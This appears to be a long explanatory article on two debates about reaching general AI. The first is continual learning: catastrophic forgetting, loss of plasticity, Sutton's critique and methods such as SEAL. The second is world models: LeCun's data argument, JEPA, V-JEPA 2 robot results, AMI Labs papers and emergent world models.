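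## Learning continually after training

In continual learning, a system keeps learning from new experience after training and retains what it already knows. A system that could learn an unfamiliar field this way would not need its developers to retrain it for each new one. Unlike people, language models mostly don't learn continually, because developers freeze their weights before release. This is why GPT-5 scored 0% for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks's profile.

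### Context, notes and weights

Suppose an assistant at an accounting firm learns that a client wants invoices in Danish kroner. It can use this fact in three ways:

- The fact can stay in the context, the text that the model is currently working from. The model uses it at once, but the fact is gone when the conversation ends.
- The software around the model can save a note and put it into the context of later conversations. The fact then lasts, but only if someone or something writes it down and finds it again at the right time.
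- Training can change the weights. The model then needs no reminder, and it can also pick up habits that nobody has put into words. But the same training may damage other skills.

People often describe changes to a model's weights, its context and its external stores all as learning. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher with the Provider Adapter, but its weights were the same, so the gain came entirely from what stayed in its context. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) takes the term "Nested Learning" from a method that changes weights, but uses it for two stores of past prompts and responses outside the model. The stores could answer nearly half of 310 test prompts, which saves computation but does not train the model.

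### Why new training overwrites old skills

When a network trains on new data, its performance on old tasks often collapses. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks. A simple example is a network with two inputs and two weights, *w* and *v*, which both start at 0. Its output is the first input times *w* plus the second input times *v*.

In task A, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the target is 2. Training raises *w* to 2 and leaves *v* at 0, because the input to *v* is 0. In task B, both inputs are 1 and the target is 6. The output is 2, which is 4 too low, and the slope of the error is the same for both weights. Gradient descent therefore raises both equally, until *w* is 4 and *v* is 2. The output for task B is now correct, but the output for task A has gone from 2 to 4.

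The network could have performed both tasks, since *w* = 2 and *v* = 4 solves them exactly. Gradient descent missed this solution because nothing in the examples of task B showed that *w* was already in use. Gradient descent would have found it if training had mixed examples of both tasks.

Mixing old and new data is also the usual remedy in practice. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, write that developers with a lot of new data most often discard the old network and train a new one from scratch on all the data, old and new. Retraining a large language model this way can cost millions of dollars each time.

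### Networks that stop learning

Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, studied loss of plasticity, in which a network can no longer learn new tasks well. This differs from forgetting an old task, after which a network may still learn new ones well.

Their main test used ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which can form about half a million pairs. The network learned to tell one pair apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 small pictures, and was tested on 200 others. It was then trained on the next pair, keeping all its weights except those of the output layer, which were reset. The tasks didn't get harder, so a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning. Its accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. This happened with every step size they tried.

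In a second test, an 18-layer network learned 100 picture categories, five at a time. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, but after 40 categories it fell behind, and it finished 5% lower. The worst failure was in RL, where a simulated ant learned to walk with PPO, a standard algorithm also used to train language models on human feedback. The ant improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed even though nothing in its surroundings had changed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

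Many units in these networks had become dormant. If a unit replaces negative values with zero and its sum is negative for every input, it always outputs zero. Its weights also stop changing, because the slope of the error with respect to them is zero. Other units had become near copies of each other. A new network starts with varied random weights, but these networks had lost that variety during long training.

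The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, restores some of it. The algorithm measures each unit's contribution by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.1 contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Every so often, the algorithm gives the unit with the lowest running average contribution new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement can't disturb what the network already does. In a layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates. That was enough to remove the loss of plasticity in the test with 100 categories, and the ant kept improving throughout the experiment.

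Dohare and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that standard deep learning "does not work" where learning has to continue. L2 regularisation, a common technique that keeps the weights small, was enough to keep the ImageNet network learning for at least 5,000 tasks. It was not enough in the test with 100 categories, where the failing network already used it. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model, and systematic tests on large ones would have cost too much. The experiments provide little evidence about forgetting, because the ImageNet experiment never went back to old tasks and the 100-category experiment kept training on all the old categories.

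### Sutton's case against language models

In September 2025, Sutton set out a broader argument in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. He thinks that language models are a dead end, and not even a good place to start, for these reasons:

1. They learn what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen if they say it. Once released, a model doesn't change when events turn out differently from what it expected.
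2. They have no goal. Predicting the next token doesn't influence anything in the world, and without a goal no action is better than another. A model in use therefore has no way to find out what it should have done.
3. The world is far too big for a training set. No developer can include the habits of one client or the way one office works, so an agent has to learn them as it goes.

Patel objected that a model will predict a user's reply if asked, that it often notices a mistake in its reasoning and changes its approach, and that RL has given models the goal of solving mathematics problems. Sutton replied that answering a question about the future isn't the same as learning from a wrong answer. He regards mathematics as a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a step in a proof but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world from experience.

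Sutton's point about goals applies to pretraining but not very well to the training that follows. An agent that RL trains to write software gets a reward for working code, and it runs the code to see what happens. His point about surprise is also too broad, because in pretraining an unexpected token produces a high loss, which changes the weights. He is right about the model after release, when this learning stops.

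A language model could still be a good starting point. When Patel asked why an agent couldn't begin as one and then learn from experience, Sutton agreed that nothing in principle prevents it. But he objected that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to those who didn't. This is a prediction about researchers, and the record of RL so far is mixed. Starting from random weights worked in Go and for simulated robots that learn to walk. But on tasks such as using web pages, where random actions rarely earn a reward, agents did much better when they started from a language model.

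They also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that no animal learns from examples of correct behaviour, and that someone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate the one before. Sutton accepted this but called such imitation a small addition to trial and error. But squirrels lack it, and nearly every ability on Hendrycks's list depends on it.

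By 2026, Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The cure would combine continual backpropagation with a separate step size for each weight, and the network would learn these step sizes along with the weights. In the example with two weights, a step size of zero for *w* would mean that only *v* changed, and the network would end with *w* = 2 and *v* = 4 without seeing task A again. The hard part is learning which of a trillion weights should not change. Javed said that developers couldn't add this method to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. It is still a research plan, which the two hope to make work in the next couple of years.

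### Whether notes and retraining could be enough

People who build language models agree that the models still need a way to keep learning after training. Oriol Vinyals, who compared GANs with actor-critic methods in 2016 and now co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He added that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, left the company to work on the problem. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says that when models fail, "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly", because they have no good way to update what they know. He also points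 out that people have no separate learning mode. He still thinks AGI could arrive by 2029.

Researchers disagree about whether a model has to store what it learns in its weights. In *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, Vinyals argues that a memory like a file system is more practical for a service with very many users. With files, all users can share one set of weights, so the service doesn't have to store and load a different version for each customer. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes the opposite approach at the start-up Engram, which plans to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model knows a company as well as an employee of several years does.

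The case for files is part of a broader reply to Sutton. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a blog post, argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it never changes. The context would hold today's facts, files would hold lasting ones, and developers would add general skills by retraining every few months. Sequoia Capital's guests explained that the programming company Cursor already does something like this. It collects data from many users of its code-completion model, then updates the weights with the whole batch, which avoids the damage that training on one example at a time would do. Javed accepts this as continual learning but finds it inefficient, since a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

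People are slow at many things, and they can take longer to rebuild a skill than the few months that usually pass between two versions of a model. Javed mentions people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, and they take two or three years to learn again by watching their feet. He offers this as evidence of how adaptable the brain is, but it also shows how slow human relearning can be.

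The reply is weaker for knowledge specific to one workplace. An employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day takes in about 5 million in a working year, too much for a million-token context. Someone or something has to choose what to write down, and Astra's results with the standard harness suggest that even a leading model is bad at choosing. Some of what an experienced employee knows, such as which complaints are serious, may also be hard to write down. The blogger thezvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, expects people to get much more out of existing models by building around their limits, but concedes that continual learning remains unsolved.

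### Methods that change the weights in use

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) taught a model, SEAL, to write its own training material. SEAL reads a passage, lists what follows from it, and fine-tunes itself on the list. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. RL rewards the lists that lead to the best answers. The table shows how many questions a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly after learning one passage at a time or 200 together.

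| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own lists, before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own lists, after RL (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the original text alone taught the model almost nothing, so the rewriting matters a great deal. Still, SEAL got more than half of the questions wrong, although the model could understand the passages when they were in its context. On puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a smaller model chose its own training settings and succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before RL. But the test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

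SEAL also takes a lot of computation, because each reward requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of RL with 50 passages and five lists per passage require 500 such trials, or four to six hours if run one after another. Every passage also needs its own set of questions and answers. When Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a series of passages, its results on the earlier ones gradually declined as it forgot them.

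*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) describes a model that keeps learning as it reads. An ordinary transformer attends to every earlier token, so each new token takes more computation as the text gets longer. This model attends only to the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step to improve its predictions of them, which stores some of the text in its weights. These updates change only part of the last quarter of the network, and a fixed part beside it protects what the model learned in pretraining.

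They also changed the pretraining to lower the loss after the model has updated itself on a text, which requires calculating gradients of gradients. In a small experiment, updating an ordinarily trained network while it read helped only slightly, but a network trained for such updates did almost as well as one that could look back at all the earlier text.

With 3 billion parameters and texts of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than an ordinary transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast, but it retained only the gist of what it had read. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass key in a text of that length, the ordinary transformer retrieved it 99% of the time and their model 6%. Their model also starts each new document from its original weights, so it carries over nothing it learned from the previous one.

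Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a model as a collection of learning processes, each of which compresses its own stream of information. The paper's model, Hope, has several levels of memory for different timescales, so that slow levels can keep old knowledge while fast ones learn new information. The paper tests Hope on language modelling and long texts, and examines how to turn a pretrained model into one that keeps learning. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applies the idea to images and adds a control on the step size to keep the updates stable. Tandon and colleagues tested a similarly built method, though not Hope itself, and it found the pass key in their longest texts only 1% of the time.

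### A test that would settle it

These experiments involve facts from short passages or single documents. None follows a system through months of work, which is what Sutton and his critics disagree about. A better test would give three copies of one language model the same job, such as handling a company's complaints, for six months without any changes by its developer. One copy would stay as it was, another would keep notes, and the third would update its own weights. Each month, all three would get new cases of equal difficulty and a test of unrelated skills.

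If the copy that updates its weights kept improving after the note-taker had levelled off, and lost none of its other skills, Sutton would be right that the weights have to change but wrong that a language model is a bad place to start. If the note-taker did just as well, frozen weights would not be much of an obstacle to general intelligence. If neither got better than the unchanged copy, the ability to learn on the job would still be missing, even if the model scored well on its first day.

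## Models of the physical world

Sutton objects that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. Yann LeCun similarly thinks that human-level intelligence requires a model of the physical world that can predict the consequences of an agent's actions, and that no system can learn a good enough one from text.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns that researchers use the term "world model" loosely, for anything from a formula for how a situation changes to a network that generates future images and actions together. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun described a simple version that takes in the state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the next state. It can leave out whatever doesn't matter for choosing an action.

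### Planning with a world model

An agent can use such a model to try out actions without performing them, for example when a robot has to push a cup 30 cm to the right.

1. The program proposes several sequences of movements.
2. The world model predicts how far each would move the cup, say 26, 18 and 39 cm.
3. The program scores each sequence by how far it misses the goal, which is 4, 12 and 9 cm.
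4. The robot carries out only the first movement of the best sequence. It then looks again and makes a new plan.

Replanning limits the effect of a wrong prediction. If the first movement pushes the cup 8 cm instead of the expected 10 cm, the next plan starts from the cup's actual position, at 8 cm.

A value function could also pick the movement, but only for the goal it was trained on. An agent can use the same world model for a new goal, such as moving the cup to the left, without more training. AlphaZero's search used the rules of Go as its model, but an agent in a kitchen has to learn its model from data.

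DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, shows that deep RL can work inside a learned model. The agent plays a game and trains a network to predict what it will see and which rewards it will get. An actor and a critic then learn from sequences that this network generates. In Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a world of blocks, DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds without human recordings or a hand-made curriculum. To get one, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make an iron pickaxe.

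DreamerV3 is evidence that an agent can learn its own simulator, which AlphaZero did not show because it was given the rules of its games. But in Minecraft, DreamerV3 had three advantages that a robot in a real kitchen lacks: it earned a reward for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond, blocks broke faster than in the normal game, and it could die and start again as often as necessary.

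### LeCun's argument

LeCun's case against language models has four premises:

1. A system with human-level intelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions in the physical world.
2. Text contains too little information about that world for a system to learn this.
3. Video and other sensory data contain enough.
4. Predicting every pixel of a video doesn't work, so the system has to predict something more abstract.

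The first premise is plausible if general intelligence includes housework, but much less so if it covers only what people do at a computer. LeCun sometimes makes a broader claim. In February 2026 he said that "agentic systems cannot exist without predicting consequences of actions" and that language models can't do this, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. That is too strong, because GPT-6 Astra predicted the effects of its moves in ARC-AGI-3. The narrower claim about physical actions is harder to dismiss.

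### A child's eyesight and the internet's text

LeCun supports the second premise with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) gives in full. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerve carried about 2 megabytes a second.

- Text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes
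- Sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI.

These figures are very uncertain. In the 2024 interview, LeCun estimated the text at 20 terabytes and the optic nerve's data rate at 20 megabytes a second, which made the visual data about 50 times larger than the text. The newer figures make the two roughly equal, but his conclusion hasn't changed.

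Bytes are also a poor measure of information. By this calculation, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text, which would take about fifty years to read. Some neuroscientists estimate that human thought and behaviour run at only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, the same 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure. A child probably learns from much more than it consciously thinks about, but the result of the comparison depends more on the choice of measure than on anything else.

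LeCun accepts that video is repetitive and considers this an advantage, since the repetition shows how the world works. A child learns that things fall by seeing thousands of them fall. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that the content of the data matters rather than its size. Fridman suggested that language, by contrast, is already highly compressed and might contain enough knowledge to build a world model. LeCun answered that intelligence needs some grounding in a reality richer than language, though that reality could be simulated.

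Children who are born blind get none of the 115 terabytes, yet they learn to speak, reason and find their way around. This shows that general intelligence doesn't depend on a huge amount of visual data. It doesn't show that text would be enough, because these children still hear, touch and move things.

The calculation also has little bearing on models trained on images and video as well as text, as many now are. Video is also plentiful. V-JEPA 2, a video model that LeCun helped to develop at Meta, was trained on over a million hours of it, more than 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake. Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, was trained on 20 million hours. Neither understands the world as well as a four-year-old, so they must be missing something other than more video. The difference could be that a child acts on the world and sees the results, or that a child learns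 in a better way.

In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun objects that language models learn by turning images into tokens and mixing them with text, which he thinks misses most of how the physical world works. This is a claim about methods, so counting bytes of data can't support it.

### Why LeCun rejects predicting pixels

A language model can give a probability to every possible next token. This is impossible for video frames, because the number of possible colour images of only 256 by 256 pixels has more than 470,000 digits. If a camera pans across a room, nobody can predict the painting on the next wall, so a network that minimises squared error produces a blurry average of the possibilities, as in the example of the turning head.

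GANs and diffusion models avoid this blur, but LeCun rejects them for modeling the physical world. He said in 2024 that his group at Meta had spent about ten years trying to learn from video prediction, using GANs among other methods, and called the attempt "a complete failure". A generator has to generate details such as a painting or the texture of a carpet, which a robot doesn't need to cross the room.

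His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It turns a video into a representation, a list of numbers that describes it, and predicts the representation of the missing parts instead of their pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, minimise this error:

$$\lVert P(\Delta, E(x))-\bar{E}(y)\rVert_1$$

Here y is a video and x is the same video with some patches removed. E is the encoder, the network that produces the representation, and Ē is a slowly changing copy of it. P is the predictor, and its input Δ indicates which patches are missing. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. If the predictor gives 0.8 and 0.3 where the target is 1.0 and 0.1, the error is 0.4.

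The encoder can lower this error by leaving out unpredictable details. In a video of a ball rolling over grass, it can keep the ball's position and drop the movement of each blade. But it could also reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same representation, and then it would learn nothing. V-JEPA 2 prevents this by computing the targets with the slowly changing copy, through which no gradient flows.

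Training a model to predict representations favours what is predictable, which isn't always what matters. For example, a driver needs to see a warning light even if it comes on at random. The averaging problem can also return, because the original JEPA makes only one prediction. If a ball could bounce left or right, that prediction may represent something in between. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review, describes a version that represents several possible futures, but says researchers have verified it only in theory and in toy experiments.

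DreamerV3 learned partly by reconstructing small images of its games, which shows that predicting pixels does not always fail. However, those images contain much less random detail than a real street, so LeCun could still be right about the physical world.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

A video model can't be used for planning until it can predict the effects of actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no rewards or descriptions of the tasks. They tested the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings.

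A person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The program predicts the results of 800 possible movements, compares each result with the goal picture in the abstract space, and searches again near the best movements. After ten rounds the arm makes one movement, and the program starts over.

The table compares V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, which imitates recorded robot movements, and with Cosmos, which planned by generating video. Cosmos ran in only one of the laboratories.

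| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, one lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, same lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose a movement, while Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose from a tenth as many options. This supports LeCun's view that planning doesn't require pixels. But Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos to robot control themselves, and believed nobody had reported doing so before, so a specialist might have got better results from it. Each percentage also comes from only 10 or 20 attempts, so chance may explain why the robot did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, though the extra goal pictures in the longer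 task may also have helped.

The robot's reliance on those pictures is an important limitation. To pick up and place an object, it received three pictures, showing the object in the robot's grip, near its destination, and in place, so a person had already divided the task into steps. Without such help, prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With only ten choices per movement, the 18 movements in this task allow 10<sup>18</sup> sequences. Assran and colleagues also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

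### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its most relevant paper so far, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), addresses long plans by stacking several JEPAs. Each level uses a more abstract representation than the one below and predicts twice as far ahead per step. The top level makes a rough plan to reach the goal, and its predictions become subgoals for the level below. The lowest level chooses the actual movements.

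In one test, a simulated four-legged robot found its way through a maze 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three. Without being programmed to do so, the higher levels kept the robot's position but lost the details of its leg movements, which change too quickly to predict far ahead. When Zhang and colleagues kept this abstract representation but planned without the subgoals, the success rate fell to 22%, so the robot needed both.

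More levels don't always help. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%, and a third made the system much worse at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to train that level. The system controlled robots only in simulation. For real robots, Zhang and colleagues only compared its plans with existing recordings. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) adds that planning with such a hierarchy is still slow and that a bad subgoal at the top causes errors at every level below it. It proposes a separate network that suggests 32 plans, from which the world model picks the best.

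*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the world model together with a network that proposes actions. It succeeded on 89.7% of tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and on 46.2% of long tasks, compared with 10.9%. LeWAM can also imitate demonstrations on physical robots about as well as established methods. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) describes a larger project, RoboJEPA, whose model has 8 billion parameters and covers several kinds of robot. Its developers claim to have found a scaling law that links computation to success at planning, but as of October nobody had replicated it independently.

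These papers show rapid progress on a weakness that V-JEPA 2's developers admitted. They don't yet show that a JEPA can learn the range of things a child can, and even the improved systems fail more than half of LeWAM's long tasks.

### World models that nobody built in

A language model might also develop a world model without anyone designing one, because an accurate model of the world would help it predict text. The best-known evidence is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues presented in 2022. They trained it to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. A second network could still decode the position of the pieces from the transformer's internal activity. When Li and colleagues altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match, showing that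 the transformer used its internal representation of the board to make predictions.

Later tests found less coherent models of worlds more complicated than Othello, which has 64 squares and fixed rules. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York. It gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads, and closing about 1% of the streets made its accuracy drop sharply. In a later study, a network learned to predict planets' orbits accurately without learning Newton's law of gravity. When the researchers trained it further to predict the forces, its answers followed no sensible law. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that in this work, predictive models matched the true world model less well as the systems became more complex.

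Good predictions alone are therefore weak evidence of a coherent world model, because a network can predict very well with a patchwork of rules that works on familiar cases and fails on others. None of the networks in these experiments was a leading language model, and a larger network with more varied training might do better.

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, even if nobody built one in. The agent takes a goal as input, and for every goal in a large set, its chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and that what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action.

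The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot will push a door ten times, and the door opens with the same unknown probability each time. An examiner asks a perfect agent to choose between the goal of the door opening more than five times and the goal of it opening at most five times. The agent chooses "more than five". Offered "more than six" or "at most six", it chooses "at most six". Both choices are right only if the probability is between about 55% and 65%. More pushes would narrow the range, while a single push would reveal only whether the probability is above or below 50%. The examiner can reconstruct the agent's predictions by repeating this for every state and action.

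Real agents rarely see the complete state of their environment. For example, a closed fridge hides its contents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose their actions partly at random.

The theorem supports LeCun's first premise, because an agent that can handle many goals in the physical world must be able to predict that world. It gives less support to his conclusion, because if a language model trained with RL ever became that capable, it too would have acquired a world model, whatever its design. Whether any training method can produce such an agent is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

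### World models and scientific discovery

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applies a similar argument to science in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He starts from a letter in which Albert Einstein described discovery as a cycle where experience leads to an intuitive jump to new axioms, and logic then derives conclusions from them. Zahavy considers AI very good at induction (finding patterns in data) and increasingly good at deduction (proving what follows from given assumptions), but he argues that it lacks a mechanism for abduction (inventing a new explanation).

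Zahavy's example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Newton's theory already fitted nearly all the observations. The best-known exception was Mercury's orbit, which shifts about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the theory predicted. Gradient Flow's *What Comes After Language Models* argues that minimising prediction error alone would have given little reason to replace Newton's theory. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly prove theorems from Einstein's premises, but the conference version of his paper, *Position*, calls it "structurally incapable" of formulating those premises. As a remedy, *Position* proposes world models that obey physics and combine several senses. It says the main bottleneck is turning what happens in a simulation into formal axioms.

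One historical case can show that prediction error was a poor guide to a particular discovery, but not that a whole class of systems could never make it. Zahavy's objection also applies to his remedy, because training a world model to predict observations provides no more reason to abandon Newton's theory than training a language model does. A world model could let a system run thought experiments, such as imagining how gravity feels to someone in free fall. The system would still need some basis for preferring a new theory when the old one predicts almost everything correctly, and Zahavy identifies this problem but does not fully solve it.

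### What robots can and cannot do

LeCun's most persuasive evidence is the state of robotics. He said in 2024 that language models can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or learn to load a dishwasher in one go, as a 10-year-old can. In July 2026 he could still point to the lack of domestic robots and of Level 5 cars, which would drive themselves anywhere a person could. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only in areas and conditions their operators have approved.

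However, systems that build on language models have made progress with robots. The company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its system π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, such as by putting dishes in a sink. The network started as a model pretrained on images and text and then learned from robot recordings. The system still made mistakes, but its performance is evidence that such a model can be a useful starting point for physical tasks.

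The lack of household robots also has other possible causes. Robot hands and touch sensors are still crude, and recordings of robots are scarce compared with text. Chores require high reliability, because the chance of a failure grows with each step, as it does in a 20-step problem. At V-JEPA 2-AC's success rate of 80%, a robot would put away 20 cups without a failure only about 1% of the time. A better world model should improve reliability, but so would better hands and more practice.

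LeCun told the Paris audience that the near-term uses of world models are industrial, such as controlling factories and engines, and AMI Labs doesn't expect to start in the home. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reports that the company has announced no products or timetable, and that its co-founder Michael Rabbat has said it is still at the research stage.
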